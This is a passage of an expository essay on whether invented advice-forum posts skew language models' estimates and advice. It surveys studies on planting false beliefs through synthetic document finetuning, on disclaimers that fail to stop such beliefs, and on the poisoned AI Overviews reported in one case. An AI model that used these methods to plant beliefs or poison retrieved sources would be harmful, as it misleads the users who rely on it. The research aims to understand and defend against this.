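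But selective posting may not skew the model's estimate in this setting, because people who ask a chatbot for advice are also a selected group, usually worried enough about something to ask. If they resemble the people who post on forums, 4.8% is the right starting estimate, and fabrication is the only source of error. If they bring up small worries that they would never post, the right figure is closer to 0.5%, and even a corpus of entirely true posts would make the model too suspicious. The second case seems more likely for most users, since asking a chatbot takes less effort than writing a post and doesn't expose them to strangers' judgment. Users who spend days writing a long account of their marriage could be more like forum posters.

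### A test with matched corpora

Researchers could measure the effect of fabrication by training copies of a model on corpora that differ only in their advice posts. They would not need to know which existing posts are true, because any hoaxes in the starting collection would be the same in every corpus and so could not explain a difference between the models.

The researchers would start with a general corpus containing a fixed number of advice posts, then replace the same tenth of those posts in three ways.

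| Corpus | Replacement posts | Share of replacements about affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Newly invented | Same as in the original posts |
| Skewed inventions | Newly invented | 20% |
| Skewed forum posts | Taken from elsewhere on the forum | 20% |

The same writers should produce both the control and the skewed invented stories, at the same average length, so that only the plots differ. Any difference in their effects would then come from the frequency of affairs. If the skewed forum posts had the same effect as the skewed invented stories, the model would be responding to how often affairs appear, whether or not people made them up. A smaller effect from the invented stories would suggest that the model had detected some sign of fabrication and given them less weight. Some of the forum posts might also be hoaxes, which would make such a difference harder to detect.

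To test the counter-argument about surveys, the researchers would make a second version of each corpus without pages that give statistics on relationships, for a total of six corpora. They would also need to train several models on each, since two models trained on identical text can differ by chance. These differences matter when the effect is small, as it was in Kamath and colleagues' finetuning experiment. They trained a model separately on two sets of about 26,000 examples, with counting examples making up 39% of one set and 6.9% of the other. The model scored 54.4% on a counting test after training on the first set and 50.7% after training on the second. That gap is about 19 questions out of 507, small enough that repeated runs could change the result.

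Each model would then complete four tasks:

- write several thousand advice posts from neutral openings, so that the researchers can count the affairs;
- estimate how many couples in a thousand experience an affair in a given year, for comparison with a representative survey;
- reply to ambiguous messages like the one about the husband's phone, so that raters who don't know which model wrote each reply can record whether it raises an affair;
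- repeat the estimates and replies for situations whose frequency the researchers left alone, such as quarrels over housework.

The writing task checks whether the manipulation worked. If the share of posts involving affairs rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, as in the made-up example, the researchers would need about 3,500 posts from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a model then wrote about more affairs but gave the same advice and the same estimate of how common affairs are, the extra stories would have changed little besides its fiction. If its estimate stayed accurate but its replies raised affairs more often, it would be basing its estimate on statistics and its advice on stories. In that case, removing the pages of statistics from the training data should make its estimates worse too.

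The researchers should run the tasks on the base models and again after assistant training, which could correct the bias or make it worse. They should also vary how much of the corpus consists of advice posts. Finetuning on nothing but Reddit dilemmas would be cheap and would probably produce a large effect, but in a commercial model's pretraining data the same posts are mixed with far more text of other kinds.

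## Do models discount stories marked as false or fictional?

Some readers reply "fake" under a suspicious advice post, and moderators occasionally add a tag, such as "Suspected fake" on the hospital baby-swap story. If models learned less from stories with these warnings, fabricated posts would do less harm.

Many warnings never reach the model. The TL;DR dataset, for instance, leaves out the comments. Pretraining text may keep a whole thread, but then the position of the warning matters, because a model predicts each token only from the text before it. For a story $s$ with a notice $n$ above it and a reply $r$ below it, the training loss is

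$$-\log q(n) - \log q(s \mid n) - \log q(r \mid n, s)$$

The model learns the story by predicting its words before it has seen the reply, so this part of training is the same whether or not a reply calls the story fake. Learning to predict the reply does train the model to predict disbelief after stories of this kind, which might help it recognise them later. A notice above the story could do more, because the model has already processed it when it predicts the story's words. Most experiments on warnings put them there, where they have a better chance of working than a comment below the story would.

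### How researchers plant a false belief

To test the effect of warnings, researchers plant false claims through *synthetic document finetuning*. They describe a world in which some false claim is true, and a language model generates thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then finetune an existing model on these documents with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Researchers usually use this method because they want a model to hold a particular belief, for example to see how it behaves when it doesn't think anyone is evaluating it. The method also suits the question of fabricated posts because the researchers know exactly which documents are false, which nobody knows for posts on an advice forum.

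Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law) and others were plausible (Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies). Another claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

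A model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues looked for several signs of belief:

- **Use in a task.** The model writes code for a smart oven, and a second model judges whether the code fits the false temperature.
- **Distant inference.** The model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out and so on how hot they run.
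- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers tell the model that its finetuning included something false, or have another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** A simple classifier, called a probe, learns to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. The researchers then apply it to the planted claim.

Most of the planted claims passed these tests, and the absurd ones did worst. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A stricter probe still separated most planted claims from genuine knowledge, but it failed on the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

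*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) adds a measure that translates a model's internal activations into words and counts terms such as "false" and "wrong". When models finetuned on a false claim stated that claim, the translations contained few of these terms, but the terms still appeared for other false claims. This suggests that finetuning changed how the models represented that claim without making them accept false claims in general.

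Finetuning on false claims may do some wider damage, however. Sutradhar and Roger also found that finetuning on a single false claim made models worse at telling real entities from invented ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to measure how far apart a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept 40 plainly true and false statements. The average gap fell from 0.88 before finetuning to between 0.67 and 0.78 after it, depending on the false claim. Finetuning on ordinary dialogues barely changed the gap, but finetuning on mathematics problems cut it to 0.75. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether or not it is false.

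Direct questions can overstate how much a planted claim guides a model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. In direct comparisons with the correct capital, the models favoured the wrong one at least 95.8% of the time. In a separate game, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matching truthful training. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so the training also caused other mistakes. A strong preference in direct comparisons is therefore good evidence that a model absorbed a claim, but weaker evidence of how often its advice would change.

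### Warnings above the text

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. A notice that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" was no more effective. When asked whether documents like these were trustworthy, the model easily spotted the notices and recognised that the documents were false, but training on them could still make it believe the claims.

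Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Negation Neglect*. Belief in their fabricated claims rose from 2.5% before finetuning to 88.6% after finetuning on documents that flagged the claims as false, and to 92.4% after finetuning on documents without the flags. The flags therefore prevented only about 4% of the increase.

One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The roughly 10,000 documents included Reddit threads about whether it was right for Sheeran to spend £4 million on a training facility. Several sentences before and after each document stated that the events were entirely imaginary, which is a far more explicit warning than most hoaxes on Reddit get.

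According to Mayne and colleagues, as summarised in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), a model could in principle learn both the content of the documents and that it is fictional, but finetuning favours solutions in which the model represents the claim as true. The solution in which the model learns both is unstable, and further training eventually moves the model away from it. A model can predict the story's words better by learning either that Sheeran won or that he wins in texts with a disclaimer. Both lower the middle term of the loss formula above, and nothing in the training text penalises the model for applying the claim in other settings. Penman suggests that length might also matter, since the label supplies few tokens compared with the document.

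Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also finetuned a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it misbehaved nearly as often as one trained on the same demonstrations without the label. This is worrying if models train on forum posts where a YTA ("you're the asshole") verdict labels somebody's bad behaviour. But a story about what a husband did differs from a demonstration that a model learns to imitate, and verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole usually come with reasons.

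### A rumour from real posts

A story about a pop star winning Olympic gold is very different from a post about a family feud. The second half of Tian and Rizoiu's study used a claim that many people had believed. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

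The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. The passages were about 45 tokens each and made up 1.76% of the training text. The models then answered 12 prompts, such as requests for a public briefing on the fires. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Training passages | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
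|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so the models had learned the story without reliably learning its details. The effect varied between seeds, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12, and the study covers only one rumour.

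The low figure for corrected posts is consistent with the results on warnings, because these corrections replaced the false claim instead of appearing beside it. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately, and found that false assertions depended mainly on the wording. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 7 of 12 answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. When the passages described charges over deliberately lit fires, no answer asserted arrests with either number.

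When a commenter replies "fake" or the poster adds a confession at the bottom, the original sentences of a fabricated post stay the same. A rewritten version could help, but nobody rewrites a hoax to say that the events didn't happen.

Adding true statements later is another kind of correction, and it had mixed results in the experiment with capitals. When false statements had replaced the true ones, further training on the correct capitals restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the card game, though, the models were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. A forum corpus is closer to this second case because it mixes hoaxes with true stories.

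### Learning which sources to trust

A model might not need a warning on each document if it could learn that some sources are unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with invented sources. The training data included questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by made-up aliases. Other training examples stated who an alias stood for, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and also contained one of two random six-character strings to mark the source. Identifications marked with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those marked with the other never did.

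A second round of finetuning included new aliases, each with one of the two strings, but no questions or answers to check them against. The model later answered questions about a new alias better if it had appeared with the reliable string. Since the strings were meaningless, the model must have learned in the first round which one to rely on. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for today's much larger models.

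The model in the experiment needed other documents, the questions and answers, to learn which source was right. A forum hoax about an unnamed bride can't be checked this way, because nobody else writes about her. The closest thing to a check is whether the story helps predict other forum posts. It may well do so, even though it is a poor guide to real weddings, because hoaxers reuse popular plots.

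Another result suggests that a model may believe hoaxes more readily when they come from a mostly honest forum. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the statements marked with each string were true. When the strings carried no information, the model relied on whether each identification agreed with the questions and answers. When the good source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false statements more than the bad source's true ones. If most stories on r/relationship_advice are true and a model learns to trust the board, it might also absorb the invented stories there more readily.

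The researchers also tried the plain words "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. Models absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias stood for, but not when asked about that person's life, such as where they had lived. Even a denial inside the claim may therefore not affect everything a model infers from it. This was a side experiment, and the researchers describe the datasets used throughout the study as toy datasets.

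Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in documents that read more like real ones. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in how much models believed the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Every document in their experiment supported the same claim, so models couldn't compare reliable sources with unreliable ones. The two studies are compatible if models learn which sources to trust from many examples of which ones prove right, and impressive names in a single batch of documents have little effect.

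Pretraining could provide that experience if each document were labeled with its origin. *Metadata conditioning* does this by putting a web address before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives the example of documents about Apple's Tim Cook, where the address helps a model distinguish a meme from a biography. The method drops the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. Models of up to 8 billion parameters performed better with this training, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer their answers. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source, and a model can use this grouping without knowing the source's reputation.

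In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for educational quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. Both studies measured general performance, so they don't show whether a model would learn fewer jokes as fact.

A full Reddit URL would mark advice posts on r/AmITheAngel as parodies because it includes the subreddit's name, but a URL shortened to reddit.com would not. Neither would identify a deadpan hoax on r/relationship_advice, since the true posts around it have the same kind of URL.

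### Training a model to treat documents as fiction

Slocum and colleagues stopped false beliefs from forming by putting the false claims into example conversations between a user and an assistant, with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer expressed the beliefs. They suspect the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document worked less well, though it did prevent belief in the absurd claims.

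Penman's method, Goggles, changes the training procedure instead of the text. Finetuning calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each of a model's internal numbers so that the model predicts the text better. Goggles is a set of small networks that Penman trained to edit the gradient before the adjustment.

1. A copy of the model reads a false document together with a note that it is fictional, then answers questions about the content.
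2. A second copy learns from the false documents without the note, while Goggles edits its gradients.
3. The training procedure adjusts Goggles until the second copy's answers resemble the first copy's.

After that, Goggles stays fixed and works on new documents. The finished model doesn't need it to answer questions. In one version the note described the documents as fictional, and in another it attributed them to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted content as false. The dentist, the novelists and the mixed entities were all invented.

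| Finetuning | Ed Sheeran's gold medal | A dentist in Portland | 24 novelists | 50 mixed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Written warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Penman's main figures are about 9% with written warnings and 91% with Goggles. The models did about as well as before on general knowledge tests, and the "fictional" version barely affected their knowledge of true facts related to the invented subjects. This shows that a model can learn what a document contains without believing it, if the training procedure discourages belief strongly enough.

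So far Penman has tested Goggles only on Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, and only with finetuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Each new note requires another round of training, which takes about 190 hours on a high-end chip. Goggles also fails if the later finetuning makes smaller adjustments than the ones it was trained with.

In the longer experiments, Penman applied Goggles only to the planted documents and trained normally on ordinary text. To do the same with advice forums, a dataset builder would need to know which posts were invented, and the available detectors can't establish that. A detector of AI writing would send many true stories through Goggles, though this would be less wasteful than deleting them, because the model would still learn their content.

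A better note for forum posts might be that the story is anonymous and unverified. That is true of nearly every advice post, so no detector would be needed. The "safety test" version shows that Goggles can convey a document's origin as well as whether it is fictional. However, Penman did not try a note that leaves open whether the story is true, and "unverified" may be harder to teach than "fictional".

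### From planted claims to anonymous stories

The experiments on warnings differ from pretraining on forum posts in ways that pull in opposite directions.

Models learn planted claims much more easily when the claims are repeated. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported it. A hoaxer's story normally appears once, plus a few copies if it becomes popular. The bushfire rumour needed only 100 passages, but they all appeared within a short stretch of finetuning. In a pretraining corpus of 300 billion tokens, they would make up about one token in 67 million. A model is therefore unlikely to believe any particular invented story, with or without a warning.

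A pattern that many stories share could accumulate. If 10% of the posts on r/AmItheAsshole in 2020 were invented, that would be about 13,500 stories, more than the number of documents that planted a single belief. But these stories have different plots and unnamed people, and most of what they have in common, such as that in-laws quarrel at weddings, is true. They could affect how common a model takes such quarrels to be, which none of the experiments on warnings measured. In the bushfire study, some answers kept the arson story but changed the number, which hints at how this could happen. A model could plausibly lose the details of a thousand wedding disasters and keep an impression that weddings go badly.

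Warnings on fabricated advice posts are less likely to work because most of the posts describe things that could happen, and Slocum and colleagues found that notices helped only with absurd claims. The model also has no knowledge that contradicts the posts, just as it has none that contradicts claims about events after the end of its training data. The stricter probe could not distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge.

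The best reason to expect models to discount fiction is that pretraining already includes an enormous amount of it, and models don't end up treating Hogwarts, the school in *Harry Potter*, as real. Sutradhar and Roger used Hogwarts to test whether a model can tell fiction from reality. Models may learn about fiction gradually, from millions of examples with different signals, which a brief finetuning run on one claim doesn't reproduce. But Hogwarts is an easy case because so many other pages describe it as fictional. A one-off forum hoax usually has only its own comment section, where the most popular replies tend to treat the story as true.

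Occasional replies calling a story fake seem unlikely to do much to keep invented stories from affecting a model's estimates of how common situations are. The stories would then affect those estimates about as much as their frequency in the corpus implies. The experiment proposed in the previous section could test this with two more corpora, both containing the invented stories with too many affairs. One would have a notice above each story saying that moderators considered it fake, and the other would have the same words in a reply below the story. The warnings would have failed if models trained on these corpora overestimated affairs as much as a model trained on the unmarked stories.

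### When the model searches the web

A chatbot can also repeat a fabricated post that it never trained on if it finds the post through a web search. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, generated summaries that Google introduced at the top of its search results in May 2024. One suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep cheese on a pizza (Fortune, 2024). The idea came from a joking Reddit comment about ten years old, according to 9to5Google. Another Overview recommended eating rocks, apparently based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

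In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, Google explained that Overviews draw on top search results and don't simply generate text from training data. The model was repeating a page that the search system had given it, so the glue incident isn't evidence that the joke had changed what the model believed. Satire can also lose its label, as the article about rocks did when it was republished on the website of a geological software company. That page was one of the few that addressed the question.

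Retrieval mistakes are easier to fix than beliefs learned in training, because a company can change what the search system returns without retraining the model. Google limited the use of satire and humour in Overviews, as well as user-written content that could lead to misleading advice. 9to5Google later reported that Overviews were recommending glue again, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. Deliberate manipulation has also continued. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that a man used Overviews to pass himself off as a professional football player.

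Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured how well models ignore unreliable sources in their prompts. They generated documents about invented subjects, such as a government agency, in the style of encyclopedias, news sites, Reddit, fan fiction and other sources, and gave each a matching web address. In the hardest task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the researchers told the model to ignore such sources and say that it didn't know. Every model still gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one.

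Models that reason before they answer did best, so current ones have probably improved on these 2025 results. The pattern still matters for advice, because personal dilemmas rarely come with a reliable document that contradicts them. The models also gave Reddit more weight than the other unreliable sources, sometimes by a wide margin. That is sensible for a question about fixing a washing machine, which many Reddit users can answer, but it would make a convincing hoax about a marriage harder to discount.

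A searching model has one advantage over a model in training because it can read the replies before it answers. Penman notes that models have no trouble with strongly worded warnings in the text they are working from. But suspicion on advice forums is seldom so prominent. Under the GPT-4o story, for example, users voted down the only comment raising a suspicion of AI, so a search tool that passed on only the post and its top replies would have left that comment out.

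## Which norms do models learn from the replies?

The GPT-4o story on r/AmItheAsshole described a conflict that never happened, but most of the people who gave verdicts on it presumably meant them. The replies to a fabricated post can therefore be fairly good evidence of what people approve of, even if the post misrepresents what people do.

Psychologists call a common practice a *descriptive norm* and a shared view of what people ought to do an *injunctive norm*. If most people sometimes read a partner's messages but think it's wrong, reading them is normal only in the descriptive sense. A model can learn descriptive norms from the events in advice posts, and injunctive norms mainly from the replies.

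A model that trains on whole threads learns $p(v \mid s)$, the probability of a verdict $v$ after a story $s$. Hoaxers change how often each kind of story appears, but readers usually judge a given story the same way whether or not someone made it up. A model that took every relevant detail into account would therefore learn much the same injunctive norm with or without the hoaxes. The hoaxes cause problems if the model misses some of those details or a user leaves them out.

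### Models trained on verdicts

Lourie and colleagues describe their work on *Scruples* as descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgments people actually make. Despite the name, their models were learning an injunctive norm, since they predicted whom the forum would blame. The researchers also tested an easier task. They took pairs of actions from the posts, such as asking a mother to quieten her toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and paid crowd workers to choose the less ethical one. (All five workers chose the library.)

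The table gives F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Predictor | Who is at fault in a full story | Which of two actions is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies only | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Best model | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The models of 2020 almost matched people at judging simple actions but did badly on full stories. Lourie and colleagues suspected that the models had more trouble following a complicated narrative than learning basic ethical judgments.

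A poor score can also hide two different problems. If a model gives a 50% chance of blame, it may expect readers to split evenly, or it may expect them to agree but not know which way. Lourie and colleagues separated these by having the model output a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict $j$, with an expected share of

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

With two verdicts, the values (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give 50%, but (1, 1) indicates high uncertainty about how readers will divide, while (50, 50) indicates confidence in an even split. This change slightly improved the predictions for full stories.

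Other early classifiers had the same difficulty with posts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) finetuned BERT to predict whether a post's top comment blamed the poster. The model was right 62% of the time, but would have scored about 75% by never predicting blame. It also scored 62% on a test set with equal numbers of each verdict, where chance is 50%. The same kind of model identified a comment's verdict 86% of the time, even with the abbreviation for it removed. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) reached 89% on comments. Comments are easier because the writer has already decided who is at fault and usually says so. These results are several years old, and current models follow long stories far better.

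Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 1.7 million judgments of short situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Many of the situations came from r/AmItheAsshole, but paid crowd workers, not the forum's voters, supplied the judgments. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Its answers matched the workers' on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The comparison favours Delphi because it had been trained on judgments from the same collection. GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples.

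Carnegie Council reported that visitors to Delphi's website soon drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the more basic objection that a system can't issue moral judgments and remain merely descriptive, because a moral judgment prescribes how people ought to act. They argued that such a system at best imitates one population at one time, whereas people change their ethics through debate and dissent. They also pointed out that Delphi's judgments mixed morality with other matters. For example, Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.

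In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defended learning from examples, arguing that this makes researchers rely less on their own moral views. They said releasing the judgments did not mean endorsing them, and acknowledged that most came from educated, white Americans. To correct shared prejudices, they proposed adding explicit principles, following the philosopher John Rawls's view that ethics must "work from both ends".

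Talat and colleagues seem right about any system that answers people directly. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own quarrel will usually get something closer to a judgment ("you were wrong") than a description ("most readers blamed the poster"), even if the developer never set out to teach the chatbot a forum's morals.

An art project shows how much the choice of replies can affect a model's verdicts. Morry Kolman and Alex Petros finetuned three copies of GPT-3 on posts from r/AmItheAsshole and comments that opened with a clear verdict. *Are You The Asshole Training Data*, which describes the dataset, explains that one copy trained on all the verdicts, one only on comments that blamed the poster, and one only on comments that didn't. According to FlowingData (2022), the second always blames the user and the third always absolves them. Vice reported that all three gave serious replies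 to absurd stories, and that one gave the narrator of a Bible story the verdict YTA ("You're the asshole") because of "over-the-top anger".

Kolman and Petros wanted to demonstrate bias rather than measure it, and the one-sided sets were far more extreme than a normal corpus. But the comments in them all came from real forum users, so selecting among sincere replies was enough to make a model's verdict useless.

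### Whom the verdicts favour

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole side with the poster more often than not. The table counts ESH (everyone is at fault) as blame.

| Source | What it counts | Share that blamed the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Individual judgments | 35% |
| Botzer and colleagues | Comments | 36% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Comments | 33% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Posts, by top comment | 25% |

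A single label per post hides disagreement among commenters. If 40% of them blame the poster, the post may still be labeled NTA, and a model trained on that label gets no information about the 40%. Posts that end in blame also attract more comments, which raises the share of comments that assign blame. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, YTA posts averaged 108 comments and NTA posts 79. For both reasons, the final labels make the forum look more forgiving than the comments do.

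The tilt towards NTA could come from the posts rather than from lenient commenters. Posters choose which quarrels to submit and tell only their own side, and hoaxers can invent a blameless narrator. Botzer and colleagues found that many favourably judged posts showed the poster as the victim of someone else's deliberate act. Favourably judged posts also tended to score higher on the ten other boards they studied, including r/relationship_advice and r/legaladvice. They argue that the favourable judgment causes the higher score, because the post exists before anyone votes. Votes therefore can't have changed the story, but a sympathetic story could independently attract both upvotes and kind replies. Whatever the cause, a dataset limited to high-scoring posts will contain a larger share of these stories.

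Verdicts also differ by topic and over time. In *Mapping Topics*, most posts about family were judged NTA, though the same words could go with different verdicts depending on the story's other topics. NTA's share of all posts fell from 65% in 2018 to 55% in 2019, so a model trained on one year's verdicts could be out of date by the next.

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues' software found 28 posts with phrases such as "mother in law" in a random sample of 5,000, and all 28 ended in the poster's favour. If the phrases made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,000. But the software searched for many patterns and was bound to find some striking coincidences, so the result is only a hint that in-laws do badly on the forum.

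#### Are men judged more harshly?

Men who post on the forum receive more blame than women. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) covers 33,421 posts that gave the poster's age and gender. The odds of being blamed were 2.21 times as high for men, which corresponds to blame on roughly 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's. This might be because commenters are biased against men or because men post about worse behaviour.

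To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for pairs of similar stories, one by a man and one by a woman. They measured similarity with a language model, and both stories had to be on the same topic and by writers within five years of each other in age. They also matched the stories on a BERT model's estimate of how likely each was to be by a man. That model was trained on text with words such as "wife" and "husband" randomly swapped.

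A fairly loose limit on how much the stories could differ gave 699 pairs, in which men were blamed 6 percentage points more often. Human raters checked 100 of these pairs and judged only 63% to be similar.

| Pairs, as judged by raters | Extra blame for men | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 3 points | −10 to 16 |
| Not similar | 30 points | 14 to 46 |

Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences between the stories. The paper's title overstates the result a little, since the interval for similar pairs still allows a considerable bias. The exception was stories about friendship and relationships, which showed a small but statistically significant bias against men. Poor matches might also explain that bias, but the exception matters because so many people ask chatbots about relationships.

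Betti and colleagues worry that a model trained on biased verdicts would reproduce the bias. A model could end up biased even if the commenters were perfectly fair, because its training data contain the raw gap between verdicts on male and female narrators. It could learn to treat a male narrator as a sign of fault when a story gives few other details. Hoaxers who prefer male villains or male victims would change that gap even if the commenters' standards stayed the same.

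### The chart about leaving your partner

A chart that went viral in 2025 appears to show r/relationship_advice increasingly telling people to break up. George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, did the analysis, and Pirate Wires interviewed him that November. Boardman, in *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier*, credits it only to "a researcher", and Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, credits it only to a Reddit user.

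Shao collected the most upvoted comments on posts since 2010 and used AI to sort them by type of advice. Levkoff, in *Should you trust Reddit relationship advice?*, puts the sample at 1.1 million comments. Advice to leave or cut contact was the most common and rose to about half. Advice to set boundaries or go to therapy also rose, while advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space declined.

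The general trend is plausible, but none of these articles gives an error rate for the AI's sorting. A comment such as "talk to him, and leave if he won't listen" could reasonably go in either of two categories. If the AI sorted such comments consistently, the errors would affect the level more than the trend.

Boardman, a psychiatrist, interprets the chart as a sign that people are losing their tolerance for difficulty, though she accepts that some relationships should end. Another possibility, which Levkoff considers but doesn't believe, is that commenters have become better at recognising unhealthy relationships. The chart can't show which interpretation is right because it doesn't control for differences in the stories.

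Suppose 90% of replies to severe stories and 30% of replies to mild ones recommend leaving. If severe stories make up a tenth of posts, 36% of all replies recommend leaving. If they grow to a third of posts, the figure rises to 50%, even though commenters' views haven't changed. The severe stories could be true, invented or better at attracting votes. Some users quoted by Pirate Wires blame AI-written posts for making the board more inflammatory. Those posts can't explain a rise that began long before chatbots, but they might have added to it recently.

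Zellers and colleagues treated the top-scoring advice as the advice the crowd found most helpful. If Shao's figures are right, a dataset of only the top reply to each recent post on r/relationship_advice would be about half breakup advice. Mere Orthodoxy concludes that chatbots will pass this advice on to their users, but cites no test of whether they do.

### From a text message to a breakup

Fabricated posts could distort advice even if every commenter is sincere and sensible. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend always asks her to text him when she gets home. In most true stories that begin this way, he worries about her and she finds it irritating, but in a few he is controlling.

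A hoaxer uses the same opening because readers will recognise it, but an irritating text message won't get many votes. In the invented version, she finds a tracker under her car, he has emptied their joint account, and his mother turns out to have been helping him. Commenters tell her to leave, block both of them and contact the police, which is good advice for the story they read.

Let $x$ be the share of stories with this opening in which the boyfriend is dangerous. Let $L_d$ be the share of replies that recommend leaving when he is dangerous, and $L_m$ the share when the dispute is mild. Among all replies to stories with this opening, the share that recommend leaving is

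$$xL_d + (1-x)L_m$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 true stories involve a dangerous boyfriend, as do 90% of the invented stories. Suppose also that commenters recommend a breakup in 90% of replies to the dangerous cases and 10% of replies to the mild ones.

| Invented stories added | Stories with a dangerous boyfriend | Replies that recommend leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 20% |
| 400 | 29% | 33% |

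The commenters apply the same standard in every row. But a user might tell a chatbot only that her boyfriend asks her to text him when she gets home. If the model relies on how such stories usually continue, the fabricated posts make it more likely to infer abuse and suggest leaving. The model would then be applying a correctly learned injunctive norm to events the user never described.

A more careful model would take into account what the user left out. Someone who had found a tracker under her car would almost certainly mention it, so a message that doesn't mention one suggests a mild case. The model should then advise leaving close to 10% of the time, however many invented stories were in the training data. Very short messages would still be a problem, since the user may not have got to the important part yet.

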